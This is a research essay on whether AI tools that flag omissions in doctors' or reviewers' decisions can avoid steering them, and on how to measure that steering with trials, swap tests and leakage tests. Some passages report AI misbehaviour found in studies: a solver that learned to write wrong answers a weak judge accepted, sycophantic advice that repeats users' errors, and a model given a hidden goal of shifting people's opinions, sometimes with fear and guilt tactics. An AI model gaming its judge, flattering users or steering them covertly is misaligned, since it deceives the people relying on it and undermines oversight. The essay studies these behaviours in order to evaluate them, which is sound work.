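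In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. The improvement was statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to only about 92 people, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two answers. The people who read debates also started out less accurate than those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve.

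Combining separate judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same kind of debate and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve their accuracy.

In Jain's experiment, two opposed analyses neither helped nor hurt raters, who may have ignored them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. In earlier experiments, debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. If so, an opponent helps mainly by adding facts, and two eloquent critics with nothing new to report may not help a person judge.

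The two sides also need to be evenly matched. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. Training rewarded the solver more when the judge accepted its answer and the critic more when the judge rejected it, whether or not the answer was correct.

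Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs with no length limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. No people judged these debates, so the experiment doesn't show whether long critiques would also have swayed a human judge.

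## Can any selection of true remarks be neutral?

An AI can steer a person without making any false claims, by choosing which true ones to make. In a debate between two AIs, each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, but this kind of steering doesn't require any. An AI that flags omissions has to choose which ones to mention, since nearly every plan leaves out more than its writer would want to read about.

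### Any useful flag moves people

Suppose the doctor in the chest-pain case put the risk of a heart attack at 10% before the troponin test, then lowered it to 2% because the result was normal. The AI points out that the nurse took the blood only an hour after the pain began. A normal result that early is weak evidence against a heart attack, so the doctor should raise the estimate most of the way back to 10%. The AI's remark is true and doesn't mention a diagnosis, but it can only move a reasonable doctor towards keeping the man in hospital.

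In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) calls a signal neutral if it leaves a person's beliefs unchanged, whatever they believed beforehand. This requires the signal to be equally likely whatever the truth is. By that definition, an AI's flag would be neutral only if it appeared on good plans as often as on bad ones, which would make it useless. An empty list of flags isn't neutral either, because a plan is more likely to be good if a useful AI flags nothing in it.

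Neutrality therefore can't mean leaving a person's opinion unchanged. A more promising definition is based on how the AI chooses what to point out.

### Expecting the worst

Suspicion is one protection readers have against selective truth. Milgrom studied this in a disclosure game, a model in which someone with an interest in the outcome can withhold facts but can't lie about them. In his example, a salesman wants a buyer to purchase as much as possible.

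Suppose the product has a quality score from 1 to 10, which the salesman can prove or keep quiet about. If the score is 10, he will prove it. The buyer can then infer that silence means 9 or less, so a salesman whose product scores 9 is also better off proving it, and so on down the scale. Milgrom shows that the salesman discloses everything that matters to the decision, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds.

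This works only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something. A car buyer can notice that nobody has mentioned fuel consumption, but a reviewer can't see which strengths and weaknesses an AI found in a proposal and left out.

The buyer also needs time to take everything in. In a second version of the game, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes the other facts are no better than the worst one he has seen, but he has to decide with less information. A busy doctor is in much the same position. An AI could try to avoid selecting by listing everything true about a plan, but the doctor might read only the first few items, and the AI would then have selected those by putting them first.

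### Twice as many rejections

Suspicion doesn't protect against a cleverer form of selection, which is choosing what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who decides which tests to run and which questions to ask an expert witness, then has to report the results honestly. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if the chance reaches 50%. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor can get a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

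The same numbers apply to an AI that helps someone review research proposals. Of every 100 proposals, 30 are unsound. The reviewer can't tell which, and rejects any proposal that has at least a 50% chance of being unsound, so without help the reviewer approves them all. A sparing AI flags a gap only in the 30 unsound proposals. A fussy AI flags those and also 30 of the 70 sound ones, where it names a real but minor gap, such as a missing date in the timetable. The reviewer knows how each AI chooses its flags but can't tell a minor gap from a serious one.

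| Per 100 proposals | No AI | Sparing AI | Fussy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals flagged | 0 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Sound proposals flagged | 0 | 0 of 70 | 30 of 70 |
| Chance that a flagged proposal is unsound | – | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that an unflagged proposal is unsound | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Proposals rejected | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Reviewer's average belief that a proposal is unsound | 30% | 30% | 30% |

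If an AI flags every unsound proposal and a share *r* of the sound ones, the chance that a flagged proposal is unsound is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*r*).

At *r* = 3/7, this is exactly 50%, just enough for a rejection. With any more flags, the reviewer would stop acting on them. Whatever the AI flags, this reviewer can't reject more than 60 proposals, because at least half of those rejected must be unsound and only 30 proposals are. If the AI flags nothing, the reviewer rejects nothing. True remarks about the same 100 proposals can therefore lead to anything from 0 to 60 rejections, depending on which ones the AI selects.

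The fussy AI does the reviewer no good at all. It replaces 30 wrong approvals with 30 wrong rejections.

Checking whether an AI makes reviewers more pessimistic on average would not detect this kind of steering, because the average belief that a proposal is unsound is 30% with either AI. With the sparing AI, the reviewer is certain that 30 proposals are unsound and 70 are sound. With the fussy AI, the reviewer is undecided about 60 and certain that 40 are sound. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a rational person's average belief after receiving information must equal their starting belief, and that rationality places no other limit on the beliefs a persuader can produce.

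The test would detect a cruder trick, in which the fussy AI pretends to be the sparing one. Reviewers would then feel certain after each of its 60 flags, and their average belief would rise to 60%.

But a change in the average doesn't prove steering either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more information to bring the other, on average, closer to their own starting view. Suppose half of all proposals are unsound, but the reviewer thinks 30% are. The sparing AI would then raise the reviewer's average belief to 50% just by being accurate.

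The switch rates do distinguish the two AIs if someone knows which proposals were sound. Both have a helpful switch rate of 100%, but the harmful switch rate is 0% for the sparing AI and 43% for the fussy one.

### What the reviewer can check

In the example, the reviewer can only react to the presence of a flag, but real reviewers can also read the flag and judge whether the gap matters. If they recognise half of the minor gaps as minor, the fussy AI's flags lead to 45 rejections instead of 60.

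An AI designed to maximise rejections could adapt by flagging 60 of the 70 sound proposals. The reviewer would dismiss 30 of those flags but couldn't tell the other 30 from the serious ones, so total rejections would return to 60. The AI falls short of 60 only if the reviewer recognises more than four in seven of the minor gaps, because it then runs out of sound proposals to flag. If the reviewer recognises 80%, the AI can get at most 44 rejections. If the AI can anticipate what the reviewer will dismiss, a reviewer with some expertise may therefore be no better protected than one with none.

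Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader can always do as well with plain recommendations as with any other signal. The fussy AI could replace each flag with the word "reject" and get the same 60 rejections. So limiting an AI to flags doesn't protect people who treat each flag as a verdict instead of checking the gap it marks.

### Four definitions of a neutral choice

A definition of neutrality should at least approve of the sparing AI and rule out the fussy one. Here is how four candidates do:

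| The choice of flags is neutral if | Sparing AI | Fussy AI |
|---|---|---|
| it doesn't depend on which conclusion the AI prefers | Passes | Fails if it is fussy because it prefers rejection |
| it is the same whichever way the draft goes | Passes | Passes |
| it follows criteria the person set beforehand | Passes if the reviewer asked only for serious gaps | Fails if the reviewer asked only for serious gaps |
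| the person would respond the same way had they found the gap alone | Fails | Fails |

**Independence from the AI's preference.** This definition correctly rules out an AI that chooses what to flag in order to get proposals rejected. But an AI with no preference might flag the same 60 proposals because it can't tell minor gaps from serious ones, and the reviewer would make the same 30 mistakes. The rules an AI follows can also favour one side without anyone intending it. The feedback tool at ICLR asked reviewers to support their criticism but seldom their praise. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* argues that an assistant that checks people's moral reasoning for logical rigour may implicitly favour cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and leave less room for emotion.

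A preference is also hard to separate from a belief. The sparing AI has to use its opinion of a proposal to decide which gaps matter, and it would be much less useful if it ignored that opinion. The definition must therefore allow flags to depend on what the AI believes but not on what it wants. An observer will find it hard to tell which of these a flag depends on, because an AI that considers a proposal unsound will usually also want it rejected.

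An AI that only confirms what people already think fails this definition, and so does a devil's advocate. The definition can also be checked with a swap test, which is easier than checking the AI's preferences. But any bias that stays the same across drafts will pass. The fussy AI, for example, passes because it raises the same minor gaps whether the reviewer is inclined to approve or reject.

The definition can also be too strict, because what counts as an omission depends on the draft. A doctor who plans to admit the man with chest pain has probably already ordered a second troponin test, so the AI would have no reason to mention it. A fairer comparison would reverse only the draft's conclusion. But such a draft can be hard to write, since the second test may be part of the reason for admitting him.

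If the person decides beforehand what the AI should look for, any bias in those criteria is at least their own. The AI must also apply the criteria to every case. Otherwise it could still pick out, for example, only three of every seven sound proposals.

The drawback is that people can't set criteria for things they haven't thought of. A doctor who asks an AI to check only drug doses won't hear about the troponin. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, imagine Geoff, who has always eaten mussels. On a beach he finds animals that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. If he has fixed in advance which features matter, he may ignore new facts, such as the animals communicating with him. Lara and Deckers use the case to argue against machines that make moral decisions, but it applies equally to a checklist.

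Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object to moral advisers that work from values the user chose earlier. They warn that such advisers give people little reason to question those values and can become echo chambers. Designers could make the advisers refuse unacceptable principles, such as maximising other people's suffering, but deciding which principles are unacceptable is itself a moral stance.

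Criteria also need interpretation. Galatolo and colleagues argue that assessing the moral importance of an action's consequences requires some background moral theory. Similarly, if a doctor asks an AI for "serious" gaps, the AI has to decide whether a 1-in-200 chance of missing a heart attack is serious.

A remark can be defined as neutral if the person responds to it as they would have responded to discovering the same fact themselves. This definition comes closest to the idea that people should weigh the evidence themselves. If the doctor would have ordered a second test after noticing the time of the first without help, the AI's only contribution was to notice it.

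Yet the sparing AI isn't neutral. Suppose every proposal has at least one gap. A reviewer who finds a gap alone and can't judge its importance has learned nothing about whether the proposal is sound, and approves it. If the sparing AI flags the same gap, the reviewer rejects the proposal, because this AI flags only unsound ones. That is sensible if the AI is reliable, but the reviewer is responding to its unstated judgment that the proposal is unsound rather than to the gap.

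The definition is also too lenient in some cases. Suppose there are three good reasons to approve a proposal and three to reject it, and the AI mentions only the reasons to reject it. The reviewer might give each reason the same weight as if they had found it themselves and still reach a one-sided conclusion. A reviewer searching alone would probably have found reasons on both sides.

Asking people whether they would have responded the same way is unlikely to settle the matter, since they may not notice the influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that people rated a chatbot that had shifted their moral judgements as no more convincing than one that had avoided moral topics.

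The second and third definitions work better together than separately. An AI could apply the reviewer's chosen criteria to every case, whatever the draft concludes. This would rule out the fussy AI, the devil's advocate and the flatterer, and allow the sparing AI if the reviewer wants only serious gaps. The criteria could still favour one side, but the reviewer could read and change them.

### If some influence is unavoidable

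The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein are the best-known defenders of the view that no presentation of choices is neutral. Their book *Nudge* (2008) gives the example of a cafeteria. Some food has to come first, and its position affects what people eat, so the manager can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the manager may as well arrange the food to make people better off, as long as they can still choose anything. By the same reasoning, an AI that has to put some flag first should choose the one that leads to the best decision.

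Their premise is hard to dispute, but the sparing and fussy AIs both influence the reviewer, and only one of them helps. Also, putting fruit first doesn't give anyone a reason to eat it, whereas a flag about an early blood test gives the doctor a reason they can examine and reject. The cafeteria argument therefore applies more directly to the order and prominence of flags than to their content. It also assumes that the manager knows what is good for people. If an AI knew the right decision that reliably, recommending it openly would be more honest than arranging the flags to lead the doctor to it.

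Lara and Deckers are more optimistic about neutrality. They propose an assistant that helps people reach moral judgements by asking questions, as Socrates did. It starts with no ranking of values from its designer or its user. The user gives a first answer, the assistant tests it, and the user has the last word. The assistant checks facts, definitions and logic, and can warn people that they are too tired or hungry to decide well. It is meant to make people better at moral reasoning, so that they depend on it less.

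Some of the proposed questions aren't neutral, however. "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" is a criticism phrased as a question. Another asks whether users know that their value is not a common one. Lara and Deckers don't want the assistant to favour common sense, but they suggest that it could prompt people to think more carefully when their views depart from common sense. People with conventional opinions would then face fewer challenges than people with unusual ones, even if their reasons were no better. Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust an assistant more if its personality resembles their own, and that added trust would have nothing to do with the quality of its questions.

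In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels reply that neutrality is the wrong goal. They point out that the real Socrates had a point of view and was "not a neutral librarian". They see a dilemma for any artificial moral adviser. If it only helps people act consistently on their existing values, it can't improve them much. If it pushes them towards better values, those who disagree must either obey it or ignore it. They suggest that several AIs with openly different outlooks, such as a virtual Socrates, a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, argue with one another and with the user.

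*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) is even further from neutral. It compares several characters for a language model acting as a moral assistant, and recommends a "Virtue Exemplar" as the default. The Socratic character would take over only temporarily, when people ask to explore their values, because it risks leaving them feeling emotionally disconnected. The stated aims include revealing people's blind spots and promoting "higher moral reasoning", which requires someone to decide which reasoning is higher.

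Using several advisers that openly take sides at least makes it easier to see where each remark comes from. In the chest-pain case, one AI could argue for admission and another for discharge, and the doctor would know to expect one-sided arguments from both. But Volkman and Gabriels acknowledge that many competing perspectives might make moral improvement harder. Someone also has to choose the advisers, and a doctor who hears from one AI that suspects the heart and another that suspects a muscle may never think of a blood clot in the lung.

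## How could non-steering be measured?

Even an AI that applied a doctor's own criteria to every draft would need testing, because a single list of flags doesn't show how the AI chose them. Trials with people can measure how flags change decisions. Tests of the AI alone can show whether its choice of flags depends on the draft, or gives away a conclusion the AI is supposed to withhold. Most of these methods already exist, though researchers developed many of them for other purposes.

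### A trial with four groups

A trial could ask doctors to decide whether to admit or discharge patients with chest pain, using the records of past patients. A misleading flag then couldn't hurt anyone, and the researchers would already know what was wrong with each patient. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) set a high standard for confirming diagnoses in an experiment on lung cancer. Laboratory examination after surgery had confirmed every malignant case, and every benign one had stayed unchanged for three years.

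Each doctor reads a record and makes a draft judgement by choosing "admit" or "discharge" and estimating the probability of a heart attack. The researchers randomly assign doctors to four groups. One group then gets omission flags, one gets questions, one gets a recommendation, and one gets no help. All the doctors have the same time to reconsider before making a final decision. The group without help shows how many mistakes doctors correct just by looking again. The before-and-after study in Nigeria couldn't separate these corrections from the effect of the AI. Each doctor should get the same kind of help throughout, because someone who has just seen several recommendations may start reading flags as hints of a recommendation.

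The participants need to be doctors. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used laypeople, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

The AI also has to be wrong in some cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If the AI had seldom been wrong, an overall average would have hidden the second figure. With flags, the researchers also need to vary whether each flag is true and whether it matters:

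| What the doctor sees | Example | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| A true and important flag | The only troponin sample is from one hour after onset. | Whether flags help doctors correct mistakes |
| A true but trivial flag | The plan doesn't mention the man's occupation. | Whether doctors change their minds because there is a flag at all |
| A false flag | The notes contain no heart tracing (they do). | Whether doctors check |
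| No flags, despite a serious gap | An empty list | Whether doctors take silence as clearance |

The researchers should randomly assign which of these each doctor sees, rather than let the AI choose. Otherwise trivial flags would appear mostly on good plans, and doctors would seem to resist them well only because their plans needed no changes. To measure the effect of an empty list, the researchers can compare doctors who see one with doctors who have no AI. If the first group corrects fewer mistakes, the empty list misled them.

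### Switch rates in each direction

The harmful switch rate can hide a tool that pushes people only one way, so it is worth calculating separately for each kind of draft:

harmful switch rate towards admission = right "discharge" drafts changed to "admit" ÷ all right "discharge" drafts

The harmful rate towards discharge uses the right "admit" drafts, and the two helpful rates use the wrong drafts in the same way. In this invented example, each group records 1,000 drafts:

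| Draft | Number in each group | Changed without help | Changed after flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, right | 500 | 10 (2%) | 40 (8%) |
| Discharge, wrong | 100 | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Admit, right | 250 | 5 (2%) | 5 (2%) |
| Admit, wrong | 150 | 15 (10%) | 15 (10%) |

The flags led to 60 more hospital admissions, half of them necessary. A study that reported only accuracy would not show this effect, because 760 of the 1,000 final decisions are right in both groups. The hospital might welcome the extra admissions, since missing a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary night on a ward. But it should know that the tool never made anyone more willing to send a patient home.

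These rates should include every correct draft, even when the AI had reached the same answer without showing it. Some measures of appropriate reliance leave out cases where the person and the AI started with the same answer, but a flag can make a doctor doubt a correct answer in those cases too.

### Movement towards a hidden estimate

The doctors' probability estimates can reveal smaller effects than a complete change of mind. Researchers can measure these with the weight of advice:

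weight of advice = (final estimate − draft estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − draft estimate)

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) connects the measure to a model in which people average the two estimates, weighting each by how precise they think it is. A weight of *w* on the AI's estimate then implies that they consider it *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own. At 0.5 they consider the two equally precise, and at 0.25 they consider the AI's a third as precise as their own.

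Doctors in the flag and question groups never see an estimate, but the researchers can record the AI's hidden estimate and use it in the formula. If a doctor moves from 10% to 30% after a flag and the hidden estimate was 50%, the weight is 0.5. Some of that movement is legitimate, because the flagged fact may itself support a higher estimate. Cases where the hidden estimate is badly wrong are the most informative. If doctors who see flags move towards it and doctors without help don't, the flags have passed on the AI's mistake.

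The formula can give misleading results when the draft and the AI's estimate are close. A doctor who moves from 10% to 20% when the AI's estimate is 12% has a weight of 5. If nine other doctors each have a weight of 0.25, the average for all ten is about 0.73, which isn't close to any doctor's weight. When the two estimates are equal, the weight is undefined. It can also be negative, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as distrust. Researchers should therefore also report the median weight and the average movement in percentage points.

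### Swapping the draft

Tests of the AI itself need no doctors, so they are much cheaper. In a swap test, the AI comments on two versions of the same plan. The findings and the tests ordered are identical, but one version concludes that the man has a strained muscle and can go home, and the other that he may have a heart problem and should stay. Here is an invented result:

| Gap | Flagged in the "discharge" version | Flagged in the "admit" version |
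|---|---|---|
| No repeat troponin test | Yes | Yes |
| No family history | Yes | No |
| No question about recent long flights | Yes | No |
| No note of whether pressing on the chest causes the pain | No | Yes |

The AI raised four different gaps across the two versions, but only one appeared in both, an overlap of 25%. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so the researchers also need to run the same version twice. If those two runs overlap by 75%, changing the conclusion reduced the overlap by 50 percentage points.

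It also matters which conclusion each flag supports. The first three gaps could all hide a dangerous illness, while the last might support a muscle strain. This AI gave the "discharge" version three reasons to worry and the "admit" version one reason to worry and one to relax, so it leaned against whichever conclusion the doctor had reached. A flattering AI would lean toward the doctor's conclusion. One case proves little, but a consistent lean across a hundred cases would be good evidence of steering. The people who classify the flags shouldn't know which version each came from.

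Some models are likely to fail the swap test. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that leading models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when the models compared the same two arguments side by side. Casual objections swayed them more than formal critiques did. A thorough swap test should therefore also vary the draft's tone and whether it belongs to the user or a colleague.

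In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by their usefulness for survival and then discussed the ranking with an AI. The AI gave better advice to people whose first rankings were better, so the people who most needed help got the worst advice. People's final rankings were worse when the advice repeated more of their own errors.

An AI's style can also reveal what it thinks of a draft. Cho (2026), in *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, built an AI that questions physics students and must not reveal whether their answers are right. Even without praise, its replies could give this away through their length, their warmth and how quickly they moved on. Cho's standard is that the reply after a right answer should be interchangeable with the reply after a wrong one. In late versions Cho could no longer tell them apart, but only in scripted conversations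 with simulated students. An AI that flags omissions can't fully meet this standard, because it has to treat a plan with a serious gap differently from one without. It could still use the same tone and format for both.

### Guessing the verdict

To test for leakage, the researchers first ask the AI for its verdict on each case in a separate conversation. Outsiders then try to guess the verdict. Suppose the AI would admit 50 of 100 patients and discharge the other 50:

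| What the outsider sees | Right guesses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 (chance) |
| The case | 70 |
| The case and the AI's flags | 85 |

The outsider who sees the flags beats chance by 35 points, but 20 of those come from the case itself. The flags add 15 of the 30 points that were still missing, so leakage is

(85 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70) = 0.5.

Accuracy by chance can be higher than 50%. If the AI would discharge 80 of the 100 patients, someone who always guesses "discharge" is right 80% of the time without reading anything.

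The idea comes from research on whether an AI's explanations help people predict its answers. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) checks whether an observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, to separate explanations that give the answer away from those that help in other ways. Language models could do the guessing cheaply, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they may ignore the explanation and rely on what they already know about the task, so it is essential to compare their guesses with ones made from the case alone. When the researchers disguised the labels to prevent the models from using that knowledge, an "explanation" that only named the predicted answer beat every real method they tested. A high score in such a test can therefore mean only that the explanation gave the answer away.

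Tests for AI tutors often use a narrower definition. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts leakage only when the tutor states part of the answer, so directional hints don't count. But hints can reveal almost the whole answer. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), 45% of the language models' interventions strongly narrowed the problem or nearly solved it, compared with 30% of the human helpers' interventions. Only 14% of the models' interventions and 5% of the humans' revealed the full solution. A test based on an outsider's guesses would detect both strong hints and full solutions.

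No useful AI will score zero, because important facts about a patient point towards a conclusion whoever selects them. A fairer test compares the AI's flags with flags that a computer draws at random from equally serious gaps in the same plan. If outsiders guess the conclusion more accurately from the AI's flags than from the random ones, the AI's selection is itself revealing the conclusion.

### Do people start making the same mistakes?

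Flags can improve each doctor's decisions and still harm a panel if they lead every doctor into the same errors. He and colleagues measured this by having 336 medical trainees each judge whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. Some saw an AI's estimates during a training workshop, some while judging the scans, some both times and some never. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

The researchers worked out how often a majority of three trainees would be right, then compared this with the figure expected if their errors were unrelated. The difference is the dependence penalty:

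| When trainees had the AI | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority if errors were unrelated | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both times | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

Having the same AI's help while judging made the trainees' errors less alike. They had no experience of reading scans, and without the AI many of them misjudged the same difficult ones. On average, each mistake a trainee made without AI was shared by 47 of the 83 other trainees. With the AI available during judging, that number was 26. Part of the drop reflects fewer mistakes overall, since mistakes spread evenly over the scans would have been shared by about 27 trainees without AI and 20 with it. But the overlap above those levels also fell, from 20 trainees to about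 5.

Experts might react differently, because they share fewer mistakes to begin with. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), AI makes a crowd's errors more alike only if different AI models share biases and people absorb them. The switch rates after false flags test whether people absorb these biases. To test whether models share them, researchers could give each doctor on a panel flags from a different company's model. That may not help much, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve.

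### How many doctors it takes

Harmful switches are rare, which makes them expensive to study. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, which *The Saskatchewan rural health study* used to plan its survey of breathing problems, gives the number needed in each group:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise in the harmful switch rate from 2% to 4%, *n* is about 1,140 right drafts in each group, and for a rise from 2% to 3% it is about 3,800.

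Benefits are much easier to detect. If flags raise the helpful switch rate from 10% to 22%, as in the example above, about 145 wrong drafts in each group are enough. A study just large enough to show that a tool helps could easily miss the harm it does.

Drafts by the same doctor also tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than drafts by different doctors. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses* had the same problem with nurses from the same hospital. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

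1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of drafts per doctor and the ICC, or intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike they are. Suppose each doctor judges 20 cases and gets 15 right, and the ICC is 0.05, as in the nurses' trial. The correction is 1.7, which raises the requirement to about 1,940 right drafts, or 130 doctors, in each group. The four groups together need 520 doctors and 10,400 judgements. By comparison, the 46 dermatology doctors who used CORA produced 521 right drafts in total. Measuring each direction separately would take more doctors still.

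Using language models to play the doctors would cost less, but the models may not behave as people do. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested models as substitutes for people in an experiment where participants saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Some models were useless as substitutes, including one that never relied on the AI and another that nearly always did. The most accurate model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points, while the difference researchers want to detect may be 2 points. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects were off by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming no variation.

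*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations made AI agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Simulated users can still help find faults before a trial, and the swap test needs only written drafts. But simulated users can't be used to measure how often a flag will lead a doctor to abandon a right answer.

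### What existing evaluations leave out

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test of whether an AI leaves people in charge. One language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and another scored the replies of 25 AI models, the newest from 2025. There are 500 messages for each of six behaviours, including correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user and helping students learn without giving them the answer.

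The average score for correcting misinformation was 40%. In these tests, the user sends a paragraph containing one false statement and makes no request. Most models neither repeated the error nor mentioned it. The average for important decisions was 39%. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

Models that scored well on one behaviour didn't always score well on others. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting users' unusual values, such as a preference for palindromes over money. People also disagree about what supports a user's agency. When 468 people rated some of the replies, they agreed with one another less than the AI judge agreed with their average rating.

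HumanAgencyBench scores single replies, so it can't measure whether anyone's decision changed or improved. It may also reward replies that use questions to steer. A reply to a student loses four of ten points if it asks no guiding questions, but the scoring rules don't penalise questions that all lead to one answer. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves don't want developers to treat the scores as targets.

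Evaluations of manipulation measure changes in people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. The model had a hidden goal of moving their opinions in one direction. For some participants, its instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

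On policy questions, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not. Yet people changed their views about equally often in both groups, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to estimate influence.

The researchers' list of eight tactics omits the selective use of true facts. The comparison group also read cards that favoured one side, so the experiments measure the effect of adding a conversation to one-sided information, not the effect of the one-sidedness itself. The questions had no established right answers, so the results can't show whether a change was helpful or harmful.

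*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study of political persuasion, randomly matched people with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The neutral conversations are a good baseline because they separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of chatting with an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that packing replies with facts mattered more than personalising them or using a larger model, which is a reason to worry about selective facts. But both studies measure how far an AI can move people when that is its goal, and an assistant meant only to point out gaps may behave very differently.

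Tests of political even-handedness resemble the swap test. Anthropic's version, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also uses, pairs requests from opposite sides across 60 topic categories and nine task types. *Clash of Languages* (2026) describes a form of this test in which an AI judge compares the two replies, then rates how fully each complies and how much it hedges. A model that writes a confident essay for a policy and a reluctant one against it will get different ratings for the two. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) adds a check on tone, using pairs such as socialism and capitalism.

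These tests measure whether an AI helps both sides equally when asked, but not which gaps it points out in a user's own reasoning. Equal treatment is also the wrong target when the evidence favours one side, as it does in most decisions about whether to admit or discharge a patient. An AI that found two faults in every plan to admit and two in every plan to discharge would look balanced but wouldn't help a doctor decide.

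### Reporting benefit and steering separately

A flag can be useful even if it changes no decision, so a test that counts changes as steering won't necessarily favour an AI that never finds anything. Most drafts are right, and the best response to a flag on a right draft is often to consider it and carry on. Flags can also improve other parts of a plan. A doctor might still discharge a patient but tell him to come back if the pain returns, so a study should compare the whole plan.

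If flags never correct a wrong draft or improve a plan, though, the objection is fair. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) subtracts the burden of giving advice from its benefit, so flags that achieve nothing count against a tool. If doctors spend a minute on each of 1,000 flags and end up no more accurate, the tool has wasted nearly 17 hours of their time. It also matters why a flag failed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) calculates how well people could have done by combining their first judgements perfectly with the AI's information. If the best possible accuracy is barely above the doctors' own, the AI had little to offer, but if it is far above, the doctors ignored or misread something useful.

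A study can avoid confusing benefit with steering by reporting a separate figure for each. With *a* as the share of right drafts, the benefit is

(extra helpful switch rate) × (1 − *a*) − (extra harmful switch rate) × *a*,

where "extra" means compared with the group that had no help. In the earlier example, the flags raised the helpful rate from 10% to 22% and the harmful rate from 2% to 6%, and 75% of drafts were right. The benefit is 0.12 × 0.25 − 0.04 × 0.75, which is zero. If mistaken discharges do more harm than mistaken admissions, the researchers can give them more weight.

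A simple measure of steering is how many more correct drafts doctors abandon after a trivial flag than without help. Two hypothetical tools could each add five correct decisions per 100, while trivial flags lead doctors to abandon 12 of every 100 correct drafts with the first tool and 1 with the second. A hospital might still choose the first tool if it were much cheaper, but it would know that its doctors were reacting to the flags without judging them well.

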